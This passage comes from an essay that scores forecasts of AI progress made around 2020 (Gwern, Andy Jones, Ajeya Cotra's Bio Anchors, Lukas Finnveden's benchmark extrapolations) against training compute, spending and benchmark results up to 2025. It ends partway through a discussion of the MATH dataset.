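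The race that followed ChatGPT was a bigger surprise. In the second half of 2020, Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and millions of people tried it within weeks. In the first three months of 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, Google announced one called Bard, Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers and Anthropic released Claude. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April and introduced its Gemini models in December.

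In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern says that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the merger and told the combined laboratory to concentrate on a rival to ChatGPT. According to Gwern, this ended work on Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that played games, controlled a robot arm and held conversations. If so, the race delayed the kind of general agent that Gwern most wanted to see, though it brought far more money to language models.

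Gwern's forecast that there would be no arms race was therefore wrong. In his defence, GPT-3 didn't start the race directly, and ChatGPT did so only two and a half years later. But other developers had already changed their approach by early 2022, so the first half of his sentence was wrong even without ChatGPT.

Model size also had little to do with the shock of ChatGPT. Gwern describes it as a somewhat improved InstructGPT (the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI post-trained to follow instructions) with a more convenient web page. Someone could therefore have predicted every scaling curve correctly and still not foreseen the shock. Gwern's technical claims extended trends that OpenAI had measured over many orders of magnitude, but his claims about the companies relied on what their researchers said in public and what they had built so far, both of which could change within months.

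### How Gwern graded his later forecasts

The follow-up of May 2022 contains forecasts for the next two years, and Gwern has since added grades in square brackets, several dated 2025. The forecasts came too late to qualify for a verdict, but they show the same weakness. Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give ordinary users direct access to their models. These companies would instead use the models behind the scenes, to rank search results or answer questions, and start-ups would build the striking applications.

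He calls this "the most important wrong prediction". He says ChatGPT created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the companies into removing all their guardrails. This is an exaggeration, because the chatbots they released still refused many requests, but the companies did give the public direct access. Gwern doesn't feel bad about the mistake, since he thinks such moments are impossible to predict and nobody at OpenAI saw this one coming either. That excuses him for missing the date and the product, but it is a weaker excuse for assuming that every large company would stay cautious after one competitor stopped being cautious.

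His other grades are mixed:

| Forecast of May 2022 | Gwern's later grade |
|---|---|
| Neural networks will take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and got sued |
| Larger vision models will resist deliberately misleading images | Not yet proven, and researchers have moved on |
| Models will learn continually once they train on new data as it arrives | Supported by research, but not yet used in practice |
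| A scaled-up Gato may or may not generalise remarkably well | Unknown, because Google dropped the project |
| At least one big shift will come as a surprise | ChatGPT |

The last of these was almost bound to come true. Gwern also left some forecasts ungraded, including a firm prediction of no major progress in self-driving cars. In August 2023, well within his two years, California allowed Waymo, Google's sister company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Gwern chose which forecasts to grade and assigned the grades in brackets himself, though the page also links to a third-party evaluation from October 2024.

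## Forecasts of computing power, spending and dates: Jones and Cotra

Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, thought Google and its rivals would respond to GPT-3 within months, while Gwern thought they were too set in their ways to respond until it was too late. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), Jones was right that companies could afford training runs hundreds of times larger than GPT-3's, but they took more than three years to carry one out.

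Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a more ambitious forecast the same year. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Her assumptions about spending and hardware held up well. She greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which explains most of the gap between her central date of about 2050 and the earlier dates her method gives with newer data.

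### What Jones meant by an overhang

Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build a far more powerful AI but don't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. He worried that once somebody noticed, the next system could be much more capable than anyone expected, because the money and chips would already be available. He thought the world was in an overhang in July 2020 and that GPT-3 would end it by triggering "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months."

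Jones based his case on what large companies could afford. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and, he guessed, another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects such as data centres, so he thought they could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Waymo was already raising $2 billion at a time for self-driving cars, which Jones thought were much further from making money.

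The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia's V100 chips at $10,000 each. Jones calculated that a petaflop/s-day would cost about $1,000 on those chips if a company wrote them off over one year. It would cost about $25 on cheaper gaming cards running at full theoretical speed, though he doubted that anyone could get that low. At those two prices, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would cost about $360 million or $9 million.

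Jones's estimates look good in hindsight. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. Given Epoch's estimate of the training compute, that is about $85 per petaflop/s-day, well inside Jones's range. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, and Jones had allowed $1 billion for a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3.

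Jones was also roughly right about text. He thought a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, because he assumed the amount of text would grow with the square root of compute. That is faster growth than Kaplan and colleagues had advised, and it matches what DeepMind found in 2022. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, using only about 120 times GPT-3's compute. Jones's figure was low mainly because he scaled up from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on too little text.

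Jones's own chip estimates and caveats, however, pointed to a timeline of years rather than "months". By his estimate, GPT-3 had needed about $5 million worth of V100s, or about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A run 100 times larger would therefore take a whole quarter's sales, and he expected several companies to attempt one. He also warned that connecting 500,000 chips was a different problem from connecting 500, and that testing new ways to do it might take longer than months. xAI later used a cluster of 100,000 much faster chips for Grok 3, which came out in 2025.

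### The largest training runs from 2020 to 2025

The table lists some of the largest training runs of the period. The GPT-3 figure follows from the compute OpenAI reported, and the others are Epoch's estimates, mostly from its database *Compute-intensive models*.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
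| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the computing power used in the largest known training run grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

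Most of these figures are educated guesses. If a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D), the rule C ≈ 6ND gives the training compute (C). Otherwise, Epoch AI estimates the compute from what it knows about the chips and the length of the run, or from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

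The largest training run most likely first passed 100 times GPT-3's computation, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, in December 2023, and almost certainly between March 2023 and July 2024. The 90% interval for GPT-4 is 26 to 140 times GPT-3, so it may have passed that mark in March 2023. On central estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the first to pass it, in December 2023, but Epoch based its estimate for Gemini partly on benchmark scores. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was the first model above the mark whose developer published enough information to calculate its total directly.

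The largest training run passed 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in 2025, probably with Grok 3 in February. Epoch AI also counts Grok 3 as the first model above 10²⁶ operations. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) had projected that the leading models would pass that threshold during 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold each year. The projection was off by less than two months.

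Epoch seems to have revised some of these estimates since. *Power & grid demand*, an unofficial web page that reproduces Epoch's data, lists Grok 3 at about 3 × 10²⁶, almost exactly 1,000 times GPT-3. It lists GPT-4.5, which OpenAI also released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶, six times Epoch's earlier figure. If the copied figures are accurate, either model could have been the first to exceed 1,000 times GPT-3. Grok 4 had passed that level by July in any case.

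The best models were not always the largest. The same page has GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 6 × 10²⁵, only three times GPT-4. By then companies were putting a lot of their compute into experiments with training methods, as Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

### Jones's forecast was late

Jones expected Google and Facebook to pass 100 times GPT-3's compute on "timelines measured in months". He later said he would take 18 months as the upper limit, which gives a deadline of January 2022. Google passed that level about 41 months after his post, and Facebook, by then called Meta, did so after 48 months, so the verdict is "late".

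Nobody was close at that deadline. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model of the time, had used a little under three times GPT-3's compute. Epoch's database puts Google's FLAN of September 2021 at about 6.5 times GPT-3's compute, but only on the assumption that the model was trained on every token in its data set. Google had also announced a model with more than a trillion parameters in January 2021, but it was sparse. Sparse models use only a small part of their network for each token, so the model's size exaggerates its training compute.

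Nine months after the post, a reader asked Jones whether he had changed his mind. He called the post "pretty 'shrill'", wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears", and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. He now thought a hundredfold increase within the 18 months was very unlikely, but still saw a substantial chance of a tenfold one. That estimate was also too high, though not by much if the 18 months are counted from his reply instead of the original post. By October 2022, the largest training runs anyone had revealed used between eight and nine times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August but did not announce it until the following March.

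He explained that GPT-3 had changed his own mind dramatically, and he had assumed that other people would react similarly. He knew of no one else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people he would have expected to do so. He still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets had turned out to be "much harder than I thought". He had estimated the size of the overhang fairly well but overestimated how quickly executives would notice it.

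Jones also speculated about what would happen at 1,000 times GPT-3. If the model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economically valuable work, he expected investment to grow until it was a substantial share of the world economy. If it wasn't, progress would "hopefully" slow to the pace of the 2010s, and the result would be merely "HyperGoogle". In 2025, models of that size were not obviously better than people across most jobs, yet companies kept increasing their spending quickly, so neither scenario describes that year well.

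### Capital spending through 2025

Jones's figures for 2020 imply that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $60 billion a year on capital projects. In 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet spent about $410 billion, according to figures compiled by the *Financial Times*. The two groups of companies differ, and the totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Even so, spending rose several-fold in five years, mainly because of data centres for AI.

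Individual training runs took only a small part of this money. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on large runs grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the $5 million spent on GPT-3 would grow to about $400 million in five years, close to the estimate for Grok 4. That is about 0.1% of what the four companies invested in 2025.

By the end of 2025, there was something like a new overhang. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could carry out more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Twenty such runs add up to about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly as many as were used to train Grok 4. A three-month run using the whole site would have been about 4,000 times the size of GPT-3's, but no developer was known to have done one.

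### How Cotra's biological anchors work

Cotra's report estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report became known as Bio Anchors because it uses biology to estimate how much compute such a system would need.

The first half of Cotra's forecast estimates how much compute it would take to train a system that can do what people do. Nobody knows the answer, but the human brain is one such system, so Cotra considered networks that do about as much computing as a brain and asked how much training they would need. That depends on the length of the tasks they have to learn. A network that learns from one-second tasks gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns from year-long tasks has to do a year's worth of computing for each piece of feedback. Cotra used several versions of this estimate,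 with tasks of different lengths.

She also included some very different anchors. One was all the computing done by the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history, since evolution eventually produced human intelligence. Most of this total comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, which gave her a wide probability distribution for the requirement instead of a single number.

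The second half estimates when somebody could meet the requirement, which depends on three trends:

- Companies become willing to spend more on a single training run.
- Each dollar buys more computing as hardware improves.
- Better algorithms get the same result from less computing.

Multiplying these together gives effective compute, the amount of computing available after adjusting for how efficiently developers use it. If *E* is the effective compute of the largest run today, *R* is the requirement and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year, then the two lines cross after

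*t* = log(*R* / *E*) / log(*g*)

years. The formula is a simplification, because Cotra did not expect the trends to continue at the same pace for ever. No company can keep multiplying its spending until it exceeds the size of the economy.

### Which inputs were right

Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared a later version of the model with Epoch's data. The comparison is therefore third-hand, and the column for actual growth is partly based on companies' plans for the next few years.

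| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's assumption | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest runs | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is not in the review, but it follows from the other two numbers in its column. Alexander considers Cotra's figures for spending and hardware prices close to what happened, and calls this an impressive achievement. She left out a third cause of growth, which was longer training runs.

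Cotra's forecast of physical compute was, if anything, too cautious. Growth by a factor of 2.8 a year from GPT-3 would have reached 1,000 times GPT-3's compute in early 2027, but training runs reached that level some time in 2025. Scored separately, the forecast would count as "early". Like Gwern's similar forecast, it was bold in 2020.

Cotra's error about algorithmic progress was much larger. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch's figure is about 200%. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves in less than eight months, rather than the roughly two and a half years her assumption implies.

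Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy that a network called AlexNet had reached on an image-recognition test in 2012. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because image recognition was a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve directly, and nobody could yet measure progress on transformative AI that way. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

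These arguments were reasonable, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that later research found the measured rate of progress can vary by a factor of ten depending on the task. By 2019, reaching AlexNet's level was easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings there, but they still had plenty left to find at the frontier. The estimate was also the weakest part of the report by Cotra's own account. She wrote that she had "done very little research" on algorithmic progress, had spent less time on it than on her other main inputs, and expected many readers to change the number.

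### How one input moves the date

Alexander describes the required increase in compute as about twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020 and that growth rates stay constant.

| Assumptions | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to a trillionfold increase | Lines cross in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
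| Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms, without her adjustment | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Epoch's figure for physical compute only | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Epoch's figure for algorithms only | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both of Epoch's figures | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the forecast for algorithms brings the date forward by about nine years, and correcting the one for physical compute as well brings it forward by little more than one further year. Cotra's actual median was later than the 2042 in the first row, partly because she expected growth to slow down and partly because some of her anchors required much more than a trillionfold increase.

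The example also shows that the anchors matter less than they seem to. With Cotra's growth rate, making the requirement ten times smaller brings the date forward by slightly less than two years. To bring it forward by the same nine years, she would have had to make the requirement about 50,000 times smaller. Critics spent a lot of time on the nematodes, but an error in the anchor doesn't compound every year as an error in the growth rate does.

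More elaborate versions of the calculation also give earlier dates. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Cotra provided tools that let readers change her assumptions. But Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for important inputs, including algorithmic efficiency, when it should have used ranges. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, the model would have given much more weight to early dates. Instead, according to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people had come to expect by 2026. nostalgebraist had come close to finding the problem. His main objection was that the forecast depended on Moore's law, the long-running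 improvement in chips, but he added almost in passing that readers should be careful about the figure for algorithms.

### Objections to the method

Alexander thinks one wrong number spoiled an otherwise good model. Others think the model was unsound from the start and that its good inputs didn't matter.

Alexander defends the anchors by noting that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. This leaves something close to the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days, and using that anchor alone gives almost the same date. One critic of his review compares this to an economist who produces a sensible forecast of next year's growth by including a 10% chance that the world ends and a 10% chance that aliens share their technology. The two might cancel, but a prime minister would be right to wonder about the rest of the economist's work. This is a good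 reason not to trust the anchors merely because their average looks sensible, and Alexander admits that the result may have been luck. But the growth rates would have produced a similar error in the date with any anchor of about that size, so the criticism doesn't change the diagnosis of what went wrong.

The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Cotra's model counts only the computation used for training. From 2024, developers made large gains with test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering a question. GPT-4 used 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but GPT-5 seems to have used only about three times as much as GPT-4 and was still far more capable. If much of the recent progress came from something Cotra's model leaves out, accurate forecasts of training compute are weaker evidence for her approach than Alexander suggests.

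Alexander accepts that progress sped up around 2024, but he doesn't think the change was big enough to invalidate the model. Another defence of the model is that using more test-time compute to produce longer answers soon costs more than paying a person to do the work. On this view, test-time compute gave developers perhaps two years of extra progress and won't keep adding progress at the same rate. Which side is right depends on how much more progress developers can get from test-time compute, and the record up to 2025 is too short to settle that.

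Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, had made a broader version of this objection in 2021. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that 2050 was too late an estimate, because deep learning might succeed sooner, and if it was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably invent something better first. Alexander calls this argument "basically on the mark", but Yudkowsky did not name a year, so his forecast is too vague to score on the scale used here.

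### Why the date cannot be scored yet

Transformative AI had not arrived by 31 December 2025, so the formal verdict on Cotra's date is "not by the scoring date". This is almost no evidence about whether she was right, because her model did not make it improbable that transformative AI would still be absent by then. The model gave a probability for every year, and its median of about 2050 means only that she considered an arrival before then as likely as one afterwards or never.

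Alexander calls Cotra's date wrong because it "no longer seems plausible", but he is judging it against newer forecasts, which could also be mistaken, especially as several of them use methods similar to hers. Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Her revision is good evidence about which way the errors ran, but it can't confirm them as an actual outcome would.

Later events could still show that the model was wrong. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Cotra will have given it less than a 10% chance, and the mistake about algorithms will be the obvious explanation. If it still hasn't arrived by the 2040s, even though effective compute has grown as fast as Epoch's figures imply, the anchors were probably too low, and the error in the growth rate will have partly hidden that.

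## Benchmark scores projected from GPT-3's results

Cotra's date may take decades to check, but people could start checking Lukas Finnveden's forecast much sooner. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he took the benchmark scores from the GPT-3 paper and calculated how they would rise as models grew. He added Google's PaLM to his graphs in 2022, then PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in 2023, and Finnveden (2023) collected the three posts under the original title. The average score stayed close to his trend, with some tests above it and others below. Developers stopped reporting most of the benchmarks before anyone could properly test the far end of his curves.

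### From eight models to a forecast

OpenAI had tested GPT-3 in eight sizes, so each benchmark had eight scores. Finnveden avoided plotting these scores against the number of parameters and extending the line, because the line would rise too slowly. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far more text than the small models needed, so they did unusually well for their size.

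He used the loss instead:

1. He read each model's loss from a graph in the GPT-3 paper.
2. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, which he took to be about five points above human performance where OpenAI reported it.
3. He averaged the scores within 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and plotted them against the logarithm of the loss.
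4. He fitted straight lines and S-curves to the points and extended them.
5. He used the laws of Kaplan and colleagues to convert each loss into a model size and an amount of text, and from those he calculated the training compute and its price.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the tests, however they reached it. Finnveden was willing to assume this on average, but not for every benchmark.

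He preferred the S-curves as a central guess, because a score has to level off as it nears its ceiling. But he thought their projections were more likely to be too low than too high, since most of the points still lay roughly on a straight line at 175 billion parameters, and with noisy data it is very hard to tell where an S-curve will bend before it does. Scores in three categories clearly did not follow straight lines. Arithmetic and word unscrambling had risen sharply after a long flat stretch, while ANLI, a test that people wrote to fool language models, had barely begun to improve.

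### What he projected

Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough, but thought a further hundredfold increase might be. He considered it more likely than not that five to six orders of magnitude more compute would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered that estimate to $10–100 billion to account for better algorithms, partly offset by a shortage of text, and then to $1–10 billion to account for five to ten years of cheaper hardware.

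These ranges are wide but probably still too narrow. Kaplan and colleagues had published two slightly different sets of constants, and switching between them changed Finnveden's compute estimates by a factor of two to five, which he treated as the minimum uncertainty. His dollar figures also look low for 2020. He assumed 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, which would put the cost of training GPT-3 at $1.3 million, while the usual estimate is nearly $5 million. Hardware then improved enough to make up for this. At his price, Grok 4 would have cost about $2 billion, roughly four times Epoch AI's estimate.

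He expected a model with near-perfect benchmark scores to be easy to adapt to customer service, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming, though companies might take years to introduce it. He did not expect it to automate most of the economy, and he thought the benchmarks gave little direct evidence about a model's ability to make long-term plans or do original science.

### One benchmark from start to finish

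HellaSwag is a test in which a model reads the start of a scene and picks the most sensible of four endings. In one example, a dog is running around to avoid a bath, and the right ending is that a woman gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Random guessing scores 25%, and people score about 95.6%. Adding Finnveden's five points to the human score puts the ceiling at about 100%.

| Parameters | GPT-3 accuracy, with examples | Rescaled score |
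|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.5% | 0.11 |
| 350 million | 43.1% | 0.24 |
| 760 million | 51.3% | 0.35 |
| 1.3 billion | 54.9% | 0.40 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.9% | 0.51 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.3% | 0.56 |
| 13 billion | 71.3% | 0.62 |
| 175 billion | 79.3% | 0.72 |

Finnveden showed his curves as graphs, without listing their values, so the following is a rough reconstruction. It uses training compute in place of the loss, which is simpler but brings back some of the distortion he was trying to avoid. If *k* is a model's compute as a multiple of GPT-3's, the S-curve that fits the eight points best is approximately

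rescaled score = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.45 + 0.91 log₁₀ *k*))

PaLM used 8 times GPT-3's compute, so its projected rescaled score is 0.91, or an accuracy of 93%. Google reported 83.8%. GPT-4 used about 67 times GPT-3's compute, so its projected score is 0.96, or 97%. OpenAI reported 95.3%.

The same curve produced both the GPT-4 forecast, which looks excellent, and the PaLM forecast, which looks poor. The curve was already too high for GPT-3, where it gives 86%. At GPT-4, it is so close to the maximum score that it can't be far above the real one. A straight line through the same points would do worse, because it predicts 112%.

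### What PaLM and GPT-4 did to the trend

Google trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens. It didn't publish the model's loss, so Finnveden estimated it from those two numbers. PaLM was above trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and had improved a lot on ANLI. It was on trend for common sense and reading comprehension. It was below trend for factual questions, working out what a pronoun refers to, and completing passages, the category that includes HellaSwag.

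PaLM's average score was almost exactly on the trend projected from GPT-3's results. Finnveden didn't give this much weight, because the average counts a broad collection like SuperGLUE the same as a much narrower test. He also pointed out that two years of better algorithms should have put PaLM above the trend, so only matching it was slightly disappointing.

His results for PaLM-2 were similar, though he had to rely on leaked figures for its size and training text. GPT-4 was a larger step, but OpenAI published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been using.

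| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder set) | School science questions | 51.5% | 96.3% | Above |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a scene continues | 79.3% | 95.3% | On it |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 77.7% | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 36.5 | 80.9 | Below |

DROP's scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4's average over the four benchmarks was again on trend, and Finnveden again thought it should have been higher, since GPT-4 had benefited from fine-tuning as well as better algorithms. This test was also easier than that of the original forecast, because he had refitted the curves to include PaLM.

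These results support his claim that scores would rise steadily with compute, at least on average. The projections were less reliable for individual tests. GPT-4 scored below them on two of the four, even though it had advantages that the trend left out.

### How Chinchilla moved the axis

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla results showed that a given loss could be reached with less compute, so the same curves now predicted faster progress. One reader overlaid the old and new scaling graphs and estimated that 10²⁵ operations would achieve what had seemed to need 10²⁷.

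Finnveden thought the reader's calculation overlooked that his projections already included part of the correction. Kaplan's laws contradicted each other beyond about a trillion parameters, and Finnveden had used the more pessimistic one there. In his projections, the amount of training text grew with compute, C, roughly as C^0.43, which is closer to Chinchilla's C^0.5 than to the C^0.27 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. In 2023 he redrew the graphs using Chinchilla's formula and counted only the part of the loss that training can remove.

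The same discovery moved part of Cotra's forecast in the opposite direction. Her brain-based anchors start from a number of parameters, and Chinchilla implied that each parameter needed more text. When Finnveden updated his copy of her model, the median compute for these anchors rose about 300-fold. The discovery was therefore a reason to expect powerful AI sooner if it would arrive when benchmark scores approached their ceiling, but later if it would arrive when networks reached the size of a brain.

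### The benchmarks ran out first

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs had used more than 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, just past the minimum that Finnveden thought necessary for near-perfect scores. GPT-4 had scored close to the maximum on HellaSwag and ARC with far less compute. High scores on DROP took longer, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 92.2 in January 2025, compared with about 96 for people. The best models had little room to improve on these tests, so developers mostly reported results on harder ones.

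That makes it impossible to say when, or whether, the whole set reached near-perfect scores. Finnveden also named an amount of compute but no year, so the forecast is too vague to score on the scale used here. For HellaSwag, ARC and DROP, though, his minimum of three orders of magnitude looks too high, since even R1's base model was trained with only about 10 times GPT-3's compute. But GPT-4 and R1 had post-training that GPT-3 lacked, and R1 wrote out its reasoning before answering, so their results don't show what GPT-3's method would have achieved with the same compute.

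Saturation weakens the comparison even where scores exist. When a model is at 95%, mislabelled questions can affect its score as much as its ability does, and most reasonable curves will predict nearly the same score. OpenAI also admitted that a software bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, so the GPT-3 scores used for the projections may be slightly too high. For GPT-4, it found about a fifth of the DROP questions in the training data, though the model did no worse on the questions that hadn't leaked.

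### A simpler attempt

*Predictions for GPT-N* used the same results without the loss. Its author plotted 63 scores against model size and sorted most of the trends by eye:

| Apparent trend | Examples |
|---|---|
| Levelling off | HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physics), RACE (school reading tests), translation |
| Straight line | TriviaQA, ARC, SuperGLUE |
| Accelerating | Arithmetic, anagrams, reversed words |
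| Sudden steps | ANLI |

The post warned that the eight models covered only three orders of magnitude in size, so extending the trends over many more was "dangerous". The warning was justified. HellaSwag scores were expected to improve little with scale, yet GPT-4 made less than a quarter as many errors as GPT-3. ARC scores were expected to follow a straight line, but a line from the smallest model to GPT-3 reaches only about 67% at GPT-4's compute, nearly 30 points below GPT-4's actual score.

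The HellaSwag mistake came partly from how the author graphed the results. As one commenter noted, accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every successful model's curve eventually levels off. A curve that flattens at 80% because the model has stopped learning can look much like one that flattens because few questions are left to get right. Finnveden's S-curves at least assumed that the remaining errors would keep shrinking.

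### The case for disappointment

nostalgebraist looked at the same graphs in May 2020 and thought the gains were modest for a model of that size. GPT-3 had set no new standard on most benchmarks, and on SuperGLUE it did "just okay". In *larger language models may disappoint you*, which he drafted in 2021, he added that GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller.

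On most tasks, nostalgebraist saw "no clear scaling trend toward human level", and he expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting. The flat curves included those for ANLI and at least five of the six reading tests, where he thought the gap to fine-tuned models was unlikely to close. A commenter replied that a flat curve might only mean that the model was still too small, as with arithmetic, where scores had stayed flat until about 6.7 billion parameters and then risen quickly. nostalgebraist thought most of the other jumps in scores were noise.

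Another reader soon found a problem with the flat curves. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, rewriting the prompt closed half the gap without any training. nostalgebraist later made the similar point that a larger model gets better both at a task and at guessing which task the prompt is for, and few-shot scores combine the two. This also seriously limits Finnveden's method, because his curves can't separate these improvements.

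In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist wrote that it "holds up well in hindsight" and that he still agreed with most of its criticism. He withdrew his claim that the paper was about the least interesting one imaginable on its subject. He also admitted that he had assumed nobody would actually use few-shot prompting, and had been "blindsided" by OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis.

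His criticism of the measurements has held up better than his expectations for larger models. On DROP, one of the six reading tests, GPT-3 scored 36.5, while the best fine-tuned system scored about 89. GPT-4 cut that gap to about 8 points with three examples in its prompt, and R1 closed it. The prediction about fine-tuning is harder to judge. By 2025, most people simply typed their requests, as OpenAI had hoped, but into models that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

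## Forecasts of exam scores and mathematics

GPT-3 already did reasonably well on most of the tests in Finnveden's graphs. Forecasters had much less evidence for predicting scores on two newer tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored 44% on it, and guessing would score 25%. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and in early 2021 no model could solve more than 7% of them.

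Professional forecasters, AI researchers and one of the tests' creators all recorded predictions, and nearly all of them predicted scores that were too low. The largest errors were in mathematics. These are also the most useful for the argument about scale, because MATH's creators had calculated that larger models alone would make almost no progress.

### MATH and the model with 10³⁵ parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems, mostly from American high-school contests. One of the easier problems is to count the different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of different colours. A harder problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions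 of x² + 2x = i. Each problem has one short answer that a program can mark, with no list of options to guess from.

The problems are hard for people too. Six university students tried 20 of them in an hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors.

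| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Extra mathematical text, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Extra mathematical text, then fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy. They assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. A line through the two GPT-2 scores in the table gives the same estimate. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points when the model became 15 times larger, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase, so the remaining 33 points would take another 26 tenfold increases.

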